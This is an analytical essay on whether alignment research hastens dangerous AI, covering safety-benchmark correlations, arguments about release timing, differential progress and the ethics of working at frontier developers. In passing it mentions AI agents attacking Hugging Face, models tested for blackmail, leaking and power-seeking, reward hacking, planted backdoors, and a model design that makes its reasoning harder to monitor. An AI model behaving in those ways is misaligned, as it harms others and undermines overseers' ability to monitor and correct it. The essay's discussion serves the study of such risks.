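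The harm from losing four weeks depends on what safety researchers would have done with them. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and researchers remove 8% of the remaining risk each year, reaching the critical moment four weeks early adds about 0.13 percentage points to the risk. If eighteen months of work would halve the risk, which is one reading of Amodei's case for slowing down, the same loss adds about 0.7 points. RLHF could plausibly have lowered the risk by more than 0.13 points, if only by giving researchers a working method to improve on, but it is much less clear that it lowered the risk by more than 0.7 points.

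### What safety benchmarks measure

Arguments about spillover mostly rely on intuition. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested some of those intuitions by checking whether more capable models score better on safety benchmarks.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which gave a table B with a row for each model i and a column for each benchmark j. Principal component analysis then found the set of weights wⱼ along which the models differed most. The capabilities score of a model is its weighted total,

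cᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ wⱼ,

and this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the whole table. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100%, unrelated rankings give about 0, and opposite rankings give −100%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
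|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37.3% |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks that another model writes | −42.8% |
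| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A high score on any of the first four tests therefore provides little information about safety that an ordinary capability test wouldn't. A company can raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, then announce the result as an advance in honesty.

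Ren and colleagues conclude that "around half" of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to general capabilities and to the computing power used in training. The figure does not describe safety research as a whole or the work of alignment teams. They left out areas without well-established benchmarks, including transparency and the detection of hidden backdoors in models, which are closer to some alignment teams' work than TruthfulQA is. Their list also includes QuALITY and GPQA, ordinary question-answering tests that count as safety benchmarks only because researchers use them to study supervision.

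The correlations don't show that safety research made models more capable. They come from comparing different models, whereas spillover is about what happens to one model when researchers apply a method to it. Suppose that a model's safety score is its capability c plus the effect t of separate safety training. If c and t vary independently across models, with standard deviations of 10 and 3, the correlation between the safety score and capability is

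10 / √(10² + 3²) ≈ 96%.

A researcher who raises t by 3 points has still made the model safer without making it more capable. To measure spillover, somebody would have to train the same model with and without the method and compare what the two versions can do. Ren and colleagues don't think norms about holding the model fixed are enough to prevent misleading claims, because researchers have drifted away from such norms before.

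Researchers have since run similar comparisons on newer models, mostly testing what models do rather than what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how likely models acting as agents are to use dangerous capabilities. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Ren and colleagues had treated an earlier version of that ranking as a test of alignment, which shows that it can be hard to say whether a benchmark measures alignment or capability.

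*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's behaviour is unsafe. Models' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The share of safe records they correctly identified correlated at only 0.16 with MMLU. The benchmark's headline score was a worse measure than either, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

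Wang and colleagues also looked at whether models avoided blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios. More capable models did somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but the correlation shrank to −0.16 across 40. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks also disappeared when the number of models rose from seven to 18. These changes are a good reason to be careful with striking correlations based on a few dozen models, including those in the table above.

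*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests models on human rights, compares models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. On this test, then, greater capability came with almost no improvement in safety.

These results support Ren and colleagues' tentative distinction between tests of what a model knows about ethics or danger, which tend to correlate with capabilities, and tests of how it behaves, which often don't. But a low correlation can also mean that a test is poor. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests meant to measure the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. They also found that accuracy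 on BBQ, often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

All this is evidence against the optimistic view that safety improves along with capability. Ren and colleagues argue that better models may be more truthful but also contain more information about weapons, so the total risk can still go up. If making models more capable doesn't also make them safe, somebody has to work on safety separately, and that is the best argument for having alignment researchers.

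### Removing an obstacle to release

Alignment research could hasten a catastrophe without making any model more capable, by fixing problems that are holding up a release. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, divides problems into those that company leaders and politicians can easily understand and those they can't. Leaders are unlikely to release a model with an obvious unsolved problem. Once researchers solve it, the release goes ahead, leaving less time for the problems that nobody in charge has noticed. Dai concludes that work on obvious problems may have little value or do harm, and that making an obscure problem obvious is almost as good as solving it.

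Suppose fixing an obvious fault lowers the risk by 0.5 points, but the company might otherwise have waited a year for the fix. Losing that year adds 1.7 points, as in the earlier example of a 20% risk. The fix does more harm than good if the chance that the company would have waited is above 0.5 / 1.7, or about 29%.

Several people who replied to Dai doubted that companies wait for safety problems to be fixed before releasing models. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to force a release even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. If they are right, companies are reckless, but alignment researchers mostly aren't enabling them, because the models would have shipped with or without the fix. Critics can't consistently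 say that companies ignore a safety problem and that solving the same problem lets them proceed.

A company may tolerate a remote chance of disaster but not an agent that regularly wrecks its customers' databases. David Krueger, who gave evidence on AI to a Canadian parliamentary committee, describes something like this as a "ditch of danger". He says in *Sociotechnical AI safety* that nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful long before it becomes trustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it is then enormous.

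Krueger imagines a developer who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths. Even at $1 million a life, the expected loss is $8 billion, eight times the profit, but the developer bears almost none of it. Better alignment reduces each system's chance of disaster but greatly increases the number of systems developers are willing to deploy.

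However, if researchers could make systems trustworthy soon after making them useful, the dangerous period in between would be short, and the worst choice would be to stop when systems were useful but not yet trustworthy. The argument therefore gives alignment researchers a reason to concentrate on the faults that customers don't notice. It gives them a reason to leave systems unaligned only if they think trustworthy systems are out of reach.

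A commenter on Dai's post was suspicious of any argument against improving something on the grounds that other people will respond badly. Dai replied that people who work on capabilities could use the same defense, since a more capable system also does harm only if somebody deploys it carelessly. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, goes further in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, claiming that nobody can tell whether a purely technical line of research will help or hinder human flourishing without some account of how people will use the results.

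### The climb to Armageddon

Even if safety work never helped a company sell or release anything, it might postpone a failure until AI was powerful enough to make the failure much worse. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare this to helping a rock climber who is bound to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will let her climb higher, but it won't stop her from falling eventually, so the kind thing is to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

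1. A safety failure will happen, where a failure means something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety work raises the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't do the safety work. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle, because its steps are plausible but most people will find its conclusion absurd. They don't extend it to precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments or locking the front door, since these don't help anything more dangerous to develop.

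A small example shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose that without safety work, AI is certain to fail early and do 10 units of harm. With safety work, it has probability q of failing later and doing 20 units. The expected harm with safety work is then 20q, so the work reduces expected harm only if q is below 0.5. The first premise sets q at 1, so safety work doubles the harm. If the later failure would do 1,000 units instead of 20, q would have to be below 0.01 for the work to reduce expected harm.

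Cappelen and colleagues call people who reject the first premise optimists. Optimists think that safety can improve faster than danger grows, so q can fall far enough. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. First, safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable they can get. Second, near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, while a powerful system can do great damage without aiming at anything. Third, even if AI helps with safety enough to keep protection roughly level with danger, danger will sometimes exceed protection by chance, and a later lapse does more harm.

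Others reject the second premise and propose to limit the damage when AI fails, like someone who puts a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary precautions, such as preparing an antiviral drug for a known threat. But they think the same fallible people would have to run these measures, that harm is usually harder to undo than to prevent, and that deaths can't be undone. They also think some precautions would make failures worse by delaying them. They concede that handles fixed to the cliff might be a good idea, because they help the climber up and also let her slow her fall.

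The remaining responses, which they group together as holism, look beyond the first failure:

- A serious failure may teach people more than a minor one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety work makes each climb end worse, repeating the climb doesn't help, and that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI.
- The benefits of AI may outweigh even a final disaster. They regard this as a gamble, since a system that could cure cancer could also design a virus.
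- If disaster is coming anyway, people might as well prevent the smaller harms on the way. They agree that this would make sense if the final disaster were certain and its date fixed, but they doubt both. An early accident might lead to precautions that prevent a later one, and AI that seems safe might attract more funding and bring the disaster forward.

As the last of these exchanges shows, the weakest part of the argument is that an early failure is a reason to withhold safety work only if it changes what happens next. Suppose development continues after the early failure, and the 20-unit failure also happens with probability c. The expected harm without safety work is then 10 + 20c, so the work reduces expected harm whenever q, the probability of the later failure with safety work, is below 0.5 + c. If c is more than one half, the work reduces expected harm even if q is 1.

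So the argument works only if early accidents change the course of development fairly reliably. The attack on Hugging Face helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, but it had led to no new laws by the end of November. It was a far smaller accident than the ones Cappelen and colleagues have in mind. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would presumably have a larger effect, though it would be monstrous to rely on one.

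The third premise is also false of some safety work. An alignment team that tests a model for hidden misbehaviour may find a serious fault, which can lead developers to stop if they believe the finding. The premise fits work that fixes faults much better than work that finds them, unless developers treat every passed test as permission to continue.

### Differential progress

Researchers who accept that spillover is a danger can still look for projects that add much more to safety than to capability. Differential progress is the safety gained per unit of capability gained,

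D = ΔS / ΔC.

OpenAI accepts roughly this standard, since *Planning for AGI and beyond* also says that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise. Some evidence suggests that researchers can raise it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability more than general capability improvements would predict.

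Current work on scalable oversight, which aims to supervise models on tasks too hard for people to judge, also contributes heavily to capabilities. A developer needs reliable feedback on difficult problems to keep a superhuman model honest, and needs much the same feedback to train a model to solve those problems. Ren and colleagues note that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for work that improves performance in mathematics. They also list the argument for the research, that without something like it nobody could check whether a superhuman model's code was subtly malicious.

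Auditing, such as using the Jacobian lens to look for planted faults, has much lower spillover because succeeding at it doesn't make the model better at anything a customer would pay for. A clean audit might still make a release easier if executives found it reassuring.

The project with the higher ratio isn't always the better one. Suppose an oversight project lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 points but brings powerful AI forward by four weeks, while an auditing project lowers the risk by 0.2 points and speeds up nothing. Auditing has by far the higher ratio. But at the slower rate of safety progress used earlier, losing four weeks adds only 0.13 points of risk, so oversight is better, with a net reduction of 0.37 points. At the faster rate, losing four weeks adds about 0.7 points, so the oversight project does more harm than good. A researcher who agrees with Amodei about how much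 an extra year or two could achieve should therefore be unusually wary of alignment work that also makes a better product.

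## Whether a worried researcher should work inside a frontier developer

Alignment researchers choose an employer as well as a project. Frontier developers pay very well and have unfinished models to study. But anyone who joins one lends their skill and reputation to a company whose leaders think its product might kill everyone. Philosophers debated whether to take jobs like this long before AI companies existed.

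### George and the next candidate

In his 1973 essay *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams describes George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The colleague replies that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the next candidate has no such scruples and would pursue the research more zealously.

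A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, tells George to take the job. Williams thinks utilitarians reach this answer far too easily. He argues that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do after they refuse. George can't keep his integrity, he thinks, under a theory that requires him to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that efficient. But Williams doesn't think integrity should always come first. In a companion case, a traveller can save nineteen villagers from execution by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams thinks he probably should.

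George is in the same position as a worried researcher who builds capabilities because somebody less careful would otherwise do it. Alignment staff are more like a chemist hired by the same laboratory to stop leaks. They don't object to their own work, only to the capabilities development it helps to keep going.

The colleague's reasoning is the replaceability argument, which holds that taking a harmful job does little harm if someone else would have taken it. Let m be the risk a person adds in the job, r the risk the next candidate would add, and u the chance that the post would otherwise stay empty. Accepting the job changes the total risk by

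m − (1 − u) × r.

Suppose a scrupulous capabilities researcher would add 10 units of risk and the next candidate would add 12. If the company would certainly hire the other candidate, accepting the job lowers the risk by 2 units. But if there is a 30% chance that the post would stay empty, the expected risk from refusing is 8.4 units, so accepting adds 1.6. The excuse that someone worse would take the job fails once that chance passes about 17%, which is not a high threshold in an industry that competes fiercely for a small number of people.

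The argument that someone else would take the job anyway has another weakness. Companies generally make their first offer to the candidate they expect to get the most done. A capabilities researcher who receives an offer is therefore likely to speed up development more than the runner-up would, even if the runner-up would certainly take the job. George does good in the laboratory only if he works slowly or quietly steers the work, and he isn't paid to do either.

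Replaceability reduces the credit that alignment staff can claim. If a researcher would lower the risk by 10 units and the next candidate would lower it by 8, the researcher's decision to join lowers it by 2 units if the company would otherwise certainly fill the post, or by 4.4 if there is a 30% chance that the post would stay empty. A nonprofit with nobody else to hire would be the better choice if the same researcher could lower the risk by 5 units there.

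The calculation also ignores complicity. A getaway driver takes part in a robbery even if another driver was ready to replace him. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. Roughly, a person's blame grows with how bad the wrong was, how freely and knowingly they acted, and how much they contributed. It is greater still if they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

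Frontier AI staff have heard the arguments and could easily find other work, so they score high on knowledge and freedom. They differ in contribution and purpose. Someone who designs training runs contributes directly to any danger the resulting model poses. Someone who audits that model contributes much less, perhaps only by making the release look respectable. An alignment researcher whose methods also improve the product falls in between. They are complicit only if the development itself is wrong, so a person who accepts the case for a careful company taking part is less to blame.

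Lepora and Goodin also hold that an act can be complicit and still be the right thing to do. They discuss the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide, where the militias who had carried out the killing controlled much of the food. Aid workers who stayed kept refugees alive but also fed the militias. Some organisations withdrew and others stayed, and decent people defended both decisions. On this account, an alignment researcher may be right to join a frontier developer but still has a duty to keep checking how much the work helps the AI race.

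### Joe Carlsmith joins Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote long reports on how AI might seek power or pretend to be aligned. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave, and published a long explanation of the move. He gives a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future, and says Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He doesn't think that any company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, that any private company should be able to impose such a risk, or that the ordinary benefits of AI justify that risk. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company build superintelligence given what people know now.

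His reasons for joining run roughly as follows:

1. The character of increasingly capable models matters, somebody has to design it, and his background suits him to the job.
2. Frontier developers can do useful things that others can't do as well, such as studying alarming behaviour in their own models, setting standards for the industry and supporting regulation with some technical authority. Anthropic is unusually likely to do them.
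3. These benefits probably outweigh what Anthropic adds to the race. When he imagines the current landscape without Anthropic, he feels worse about it.
4. Even if Anthropic does more harm than good, a particular person there may still do good, and may be morally right to stay. He has this intuition about Evan Hubinger, for instance.

The third step repeats the company-level argument, and Carlsmith says he is less sure of it than he would like. He warns against trusting any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at crippling commercial cost, and notes that imagining a world without Anthropic requires considering what its staff would do instead. The fourth step is therefore important, because it means taking the job could be right even if he is wrong about the company, but it rests mostly on intuition. He grants that someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect, to a first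 approximation, to strengthen whatever it already does. A person in a specialised role can be an exception, but almost everyone who takes such a role will believe they are one.

Carlsmith also takes up objections to his own decision, and concedes a good deal:

- A document telling Claude not to seize power is useless if the real danger is a model that ignores its instructions. He has some sympathy with this, but still thinks the work worth trying.
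- People who want AI development restrained should perhaps work outside the companies that would be restrained. He agrees that restraint is extremely important, but points out that most versions of it buy time for safety research, so somebody has to do the research.
- Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, which encourages groupthink and makes people reluctant to criticise it. He accepts that he is adding to the problem.
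- Joining signals more approval of the company than he feels. He wrote the post partly to correct this.

Carlsmith's conditions for leaving are rather personal. He would see it as a strong reason to go if he could no longer write in public as much, or as freely, as he wanted. He hopes he would admit it and leave if he came to think that joining had been a mistake. He expects that the most likely reason would be better work elsewhere rather than an ethical objection to the company. He also says that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader asked what circumstances would call for that. It's the right question, because employees who had written down in advance which broken promise or test result would make them resign would have something to hold themselves to. Carlsmith's conditions all depend on his judgement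 at the time, after months or years among colleagues who have decided to stay.

Another reader asked why Carlsmith hadn't signed the Statement on Superintelligence, the 2025 call for a prohibition. He replied that he supported the right kind of global prohibition but had got stuck on the clause requiring strong public buy-in, wanted to think it through, and might still sign. That is a respectable reason for a philosopher, but it meant the statement had one fewer signatory from Anthropic.

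### The tobacco comparison

Some critics think the discussion is too polite. In an online argument about the character of people who work at AI companies, an Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote that it takes less of a moral failure to work at one than at a tobacco company, even though the effects on the world can be much worse. A critic called this special pleading. He pointed out that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill about 8 billion, so even a 10% chance of that is an expected 800 million deaths, or about a century of deaths from tobacco. He thought AI workers feel better about themselves mainly because nobody has yet stigmatised their industry. He argued that they are clever people who have heard the warnings from their own chief executives, unlike a cigarette salesman who needs to feed a family.

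The employee replied that counting expected deaths is the wrong way to judge people who don't share the critic's beliefs about the danger. He agreed that for someone who did share them, a typical job at an AI company would be the worse moral failure. He thinks his own job reduces the risk of extinction, but puts the chance that it is a terrible mistake at about 25%. Others answered that ignorance is a poor excuse for people who had every chance to find out, and he accepted that many of them might be guilty of something like negligence.

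The reply works for people who sincerely think the danger is small, but it does little for someone who shares Carlsmith's estimate. That person would have to argue that their own job lowers the risk. With a 25% chance of the bad case, the bet is favourable if the work would do as much harm in that case as it does good in the other, but anyone who thinks the harm could be more than three times as large as the good should stop.

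Tobacco companies also employed people to make their product safer. Real research produced filters and low-tar cigarettes, which reassured millions of smokers who might otherwise have quit. But smokers inhaled more deeply, and the death rate barely changed. Most of the chemists may have been sincere, yet their employers used the research to reassure customers whether or not it made cigarettes safer. An alignment researcher should fear most that their own work will be used in the same way.

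Researchers who work only outside the companies avoid or at least reduce that risk. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in August 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026), he had enjoyed the job but left because he saw so much danger in companies using AI to build better AI. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and published a detailed report that August, so outside work can change what the public knows. But METR could do this only because OpenAI gave it access and a staff contact. That contact was himself a safety researcher, so outside assessors need some safety researchers to stay at the companies.

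### What equity does to judgement

Carlsmith's post drew a long argument about money. Frontier developers give staff much of their pay in shares, so an employee who persuades the company to halt a profitable model loses money. One reader suggested that anyone who judges whether models are safe should refuse shares as a basic precaution.

An Anthropic employee answered that when he argued internally for commercially costly measures, he didn't notice his equity influencing him at all. Someone replied that people are often unaware of what influences them. The employee conceded this, and said his social circle, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge put much more pressure on his judgement. He is quite possibly right, but that isn't reassuring, because a company can replace equity with cash but can't stop employees from liking their colleagues.

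Another participant thought that owning shares might even help inside the company, because someone who asks colleagues to accept a loss is more persuasive if they will share it. He thought owning shares would make the person less persuasive to outsiders, since many people already assume that warnings of extinction are good for business.

Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now and says he will reconsider as his role changes. He grants that the conflict of interest is real, especially for leaders, but also gives weight to what he could donate and to security, freedom and perhaps having children. He also distinguishes several policies that critics conflate. A company could pay everyone in cash, pay only its safety staff in cash at the same total value, or expect safety staff to give up their shares with nothing in return. The last policy would make safety jobs less attractive than capabilities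 jobs, and some good researchers would choose capabilities jobs for the higher pay.

Donating the money seems like a simple solution, and some employees have committed to giving a lot. One said he had made a legally binding pledge to give half his equity to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. Another said Anthropic matches relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter.

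But donation changes the conflict more than it removes it. If an early employee with $10 million in shares pledges half, charities get $5 million from the employee and $15 million from the match. If the match rises and falls with the share price, a 10% drop costs the employee $0.5 million on the half they keep and costs the charities $2 million. An employee who cares about those charities, some of which may work on AI safety, now has an unselfish reason to want the company to prosper, and that is easier to act on with a clear conscience than a selfish one.

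Anthropic's stock-market listing a year later raised the sums involved. Before the listing, staff could sell shares only when the company arranged a sale. In May 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A second sale, in April 2026, was at $25.91 a share, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Anthropic went public that November at $83 a share. An employee who had sold as many shares as allowed in April to escape the conflict would have received less than a third of the listing price for them.

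By the end of June, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98 billion more than it would cost to exercise them. That is about $18 million for each of the 5,300 people the company employed in September, though some of the options belong to people who have left, and the rest may be unevenly spread. Almost half of that value was in options that hadn't vested or that holders couldn't yet exercise. People who resign usually forfeit unvested awards, so quitting on principle can mean giving up a very large amount of money.

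The listing also changed when staff can sell. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company's first results. From then on, most of them must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, or 60 for many staff. Executives use such plans more often than ordinary employees do. Further restrictions lift in stages during 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

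These rules prevent insider trading, and they should let executives share sensitive information more widely inside the company. They also mean that a researcher who discovers that a model is dangerous can't sell their shares the next day. If the discovery stops a release, the researcher's savings fall with everybody else's. But a worried employee can now set up a plan that sells their shares steadily whatever happens, and have little left at stake after a year or two. Carlsmith had no such option when he joined. Anyone at Anthropic who says that their shares don't affect them can now support that claim by setting up such a plan.

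The shares also affect who controls the company. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the trustees tried to force a costly halt, some of the people who could overrule them would be those with the most to lose from it.

### What staff may say

Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to speak before he accepted the job. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his own work there. He may write what he likes on other subjects, including AI risk, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informed about upcoming pieces. The arrangement is generous for a large company, and a less well-known recruit might not get it. Carlsmith acknowledges that social pressure and busyness can keep people quiet even when no rule does.

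In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise the company, or even to mention the promise, and that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left that spring without signing, risking shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity, and the company dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist hostile to OpenAI, maintains that as of July 2025 it could still forbid former employees to sell their shares. If so, that would be a serious power, since people can't live on shares they can never sell. Anthropic has had its own controversy over secret non-disparagement agreements, which Carlsmith mentions in his post.

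By September 2026 researchers seemed much freer to speak. AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he could say so. On 1 October OpenAI fired both of them and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang.

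OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, in ways that went beyond what they had disclosed, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. Korbak, who had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

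Later reporting makes the dispute look more like a leak inquiry. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, a September article had revealed that Astra's design makes its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its models to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal messages. They deny breaking any rules. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with outsiders.

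Outsiders can't tell who is right about the messages. But all three had criticised the industry openly for weeks before OpenAI acted, so the firings are weak evidence that it punishes opinions. They are better evidence that working closely with outside safety organisations is risky for staff, who may not learn what the company forbids until they have done it. Wang warned that the remaining staff will draw that conclusion, and they may even if OpenAI's account is accurate. In a letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three urged it to keep its promise to admit outside monitors, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with the monitors.

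### Soares and Nanda on false approval

Nate Soares and Neel Nanda had already argued in public about a milder restriction. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, said that large companies let employees give interviews only if the company trusts them not to generate damaging headlines. Communications departments often want the right to edit a podcast before it appears. An employee can say a fair amount about danger, especially in jargon such as "self-exfiltration", which alarms fewer people than talk of a model escaping from a data centre. But someone who kept telling interviewers that development should stop would probably lose permission to give interviews, and might lose their job if they continued without it.

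Soares found this disturbing. His argument has roughly three steps:

1. Companies justify dangerous work partly by pointing to the alignment researchers they employ.
2. When those researchers talk cheerfully about technical progress and never say that the situation is insane, the public concludes that the scientists have it under control.
3. A researcher who believes that the world should stop, and stays at a company that won't let them say so, therefore helps to mislead people about a matter of life and death.

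He wanted researchers to mention in passing, at the start or end of an ordinary technical interview, that they think a halt would be better, not to spend two hours denouncing the industry. If a company revoked someone's permission to say this, he thought working there would be substantially worse than taking the next best job, and that leaving publicly would do more good.

Nanda granted that people who watch his own interviews may draw some wrong conclusions, and called this a real drawback. He thinks it is outweighed, because interviews are a small part of his effect on the world compared with his research and with persuading colleagues to use safer methods. He also thinks Soares reads too much into a media policy. A large company has groups with different jobs, and the press officer who turns down an interview has no say over how engineers train the next model, so a company could be overcautious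 with journalists and still listen to its safety staff.

Nanda is right that a media policy is poor evidence about how a company would handle a dangerous model. But that doesn't answer Soares's second step, because the audience gets the wrong impression whatever the company's reasons for the policy. Soares accepted that the rule might be mere bureaucratic habit. In that case, he said, the researcher can use the first warning to explain why this subject differs from an employee's opinions on other political matters, and to find out whether senior people agree. That seems good advice, and a smaller sacrifice than resigning. It works best for someone as prominent as Nanda, whom Google would be embarrassed to lose.

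They also disagreed about what would happen if alignment researchers resigned together. Soares thought a mass resignation citing the recklessness of the race would shock policymakers into paying attention. Nanda doubted it, because much ordinary product work, such as reducing sycophancy or reward hacking, looks like alignment to a politician, and most of the people who do it wouldn't leave. The company could then truthfully say that it still had a large team working to make models do what people want. He expected the publicity to have some effect as whistleblowing, but perhaps not much in the political climate of the time.

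In 2026, Hubinger and Marks stayed at Anthropic and said publicly that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, which supports Soares's view that a company can tolerate such statements. Their statements and Coxon's resignation set off a national argument, so a few people evidently can get attention without a mass resignation. But Nanda's doubts about politics also look sound, since the argument had produced no new law by the end of November. Nobody has tried the mass resignation. More than a thousand employees signed the July letter asking for tools to slow AI development, but they could do that without leaving their jobs.

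### Leaving in 2026

Some safety staff have resigned publicly. Jan Leike, who led alignment at OpenAI, quit in May 2024, complaining that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Three people who left different companies in 2026 gave quite different reasons.

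Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February with a letter warning that the world was in peril. According to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), he wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most and mentioned bioterrorism among other dangers. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he never gave a specific reason for leaving, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that week. The letter was widely covered, but it is hard to point to anything it changed. It didn't make clear which decision Anthropic had got wrong, so the company had nothing specific to correct.

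Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, announced his resignation on 14 September. In his resignation post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*, he says that capabilities are improving much faster than anyone's understanding of alignment, and that companies might build superintelligence within a few years. He wants them to coordinate to end what he calls a manic race, and remains optimistic that safe development is possible. He made no specific accusation against Google. He then went to work at BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety, according to 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026).

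Chughtai's announcement can't have caused that week's most striking statements, because they came first. Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September, and Asianet Newsable reports that Demis Hassabis, Chughtai's chief executive, endorsed it the next day. At most, Chughtai added weight to an argument already under way. His new work may have a more lasting effect. If BlueDot trains several people who would otherwise never have entered the field, he could easily do more for alignment there than by staying in his old job.

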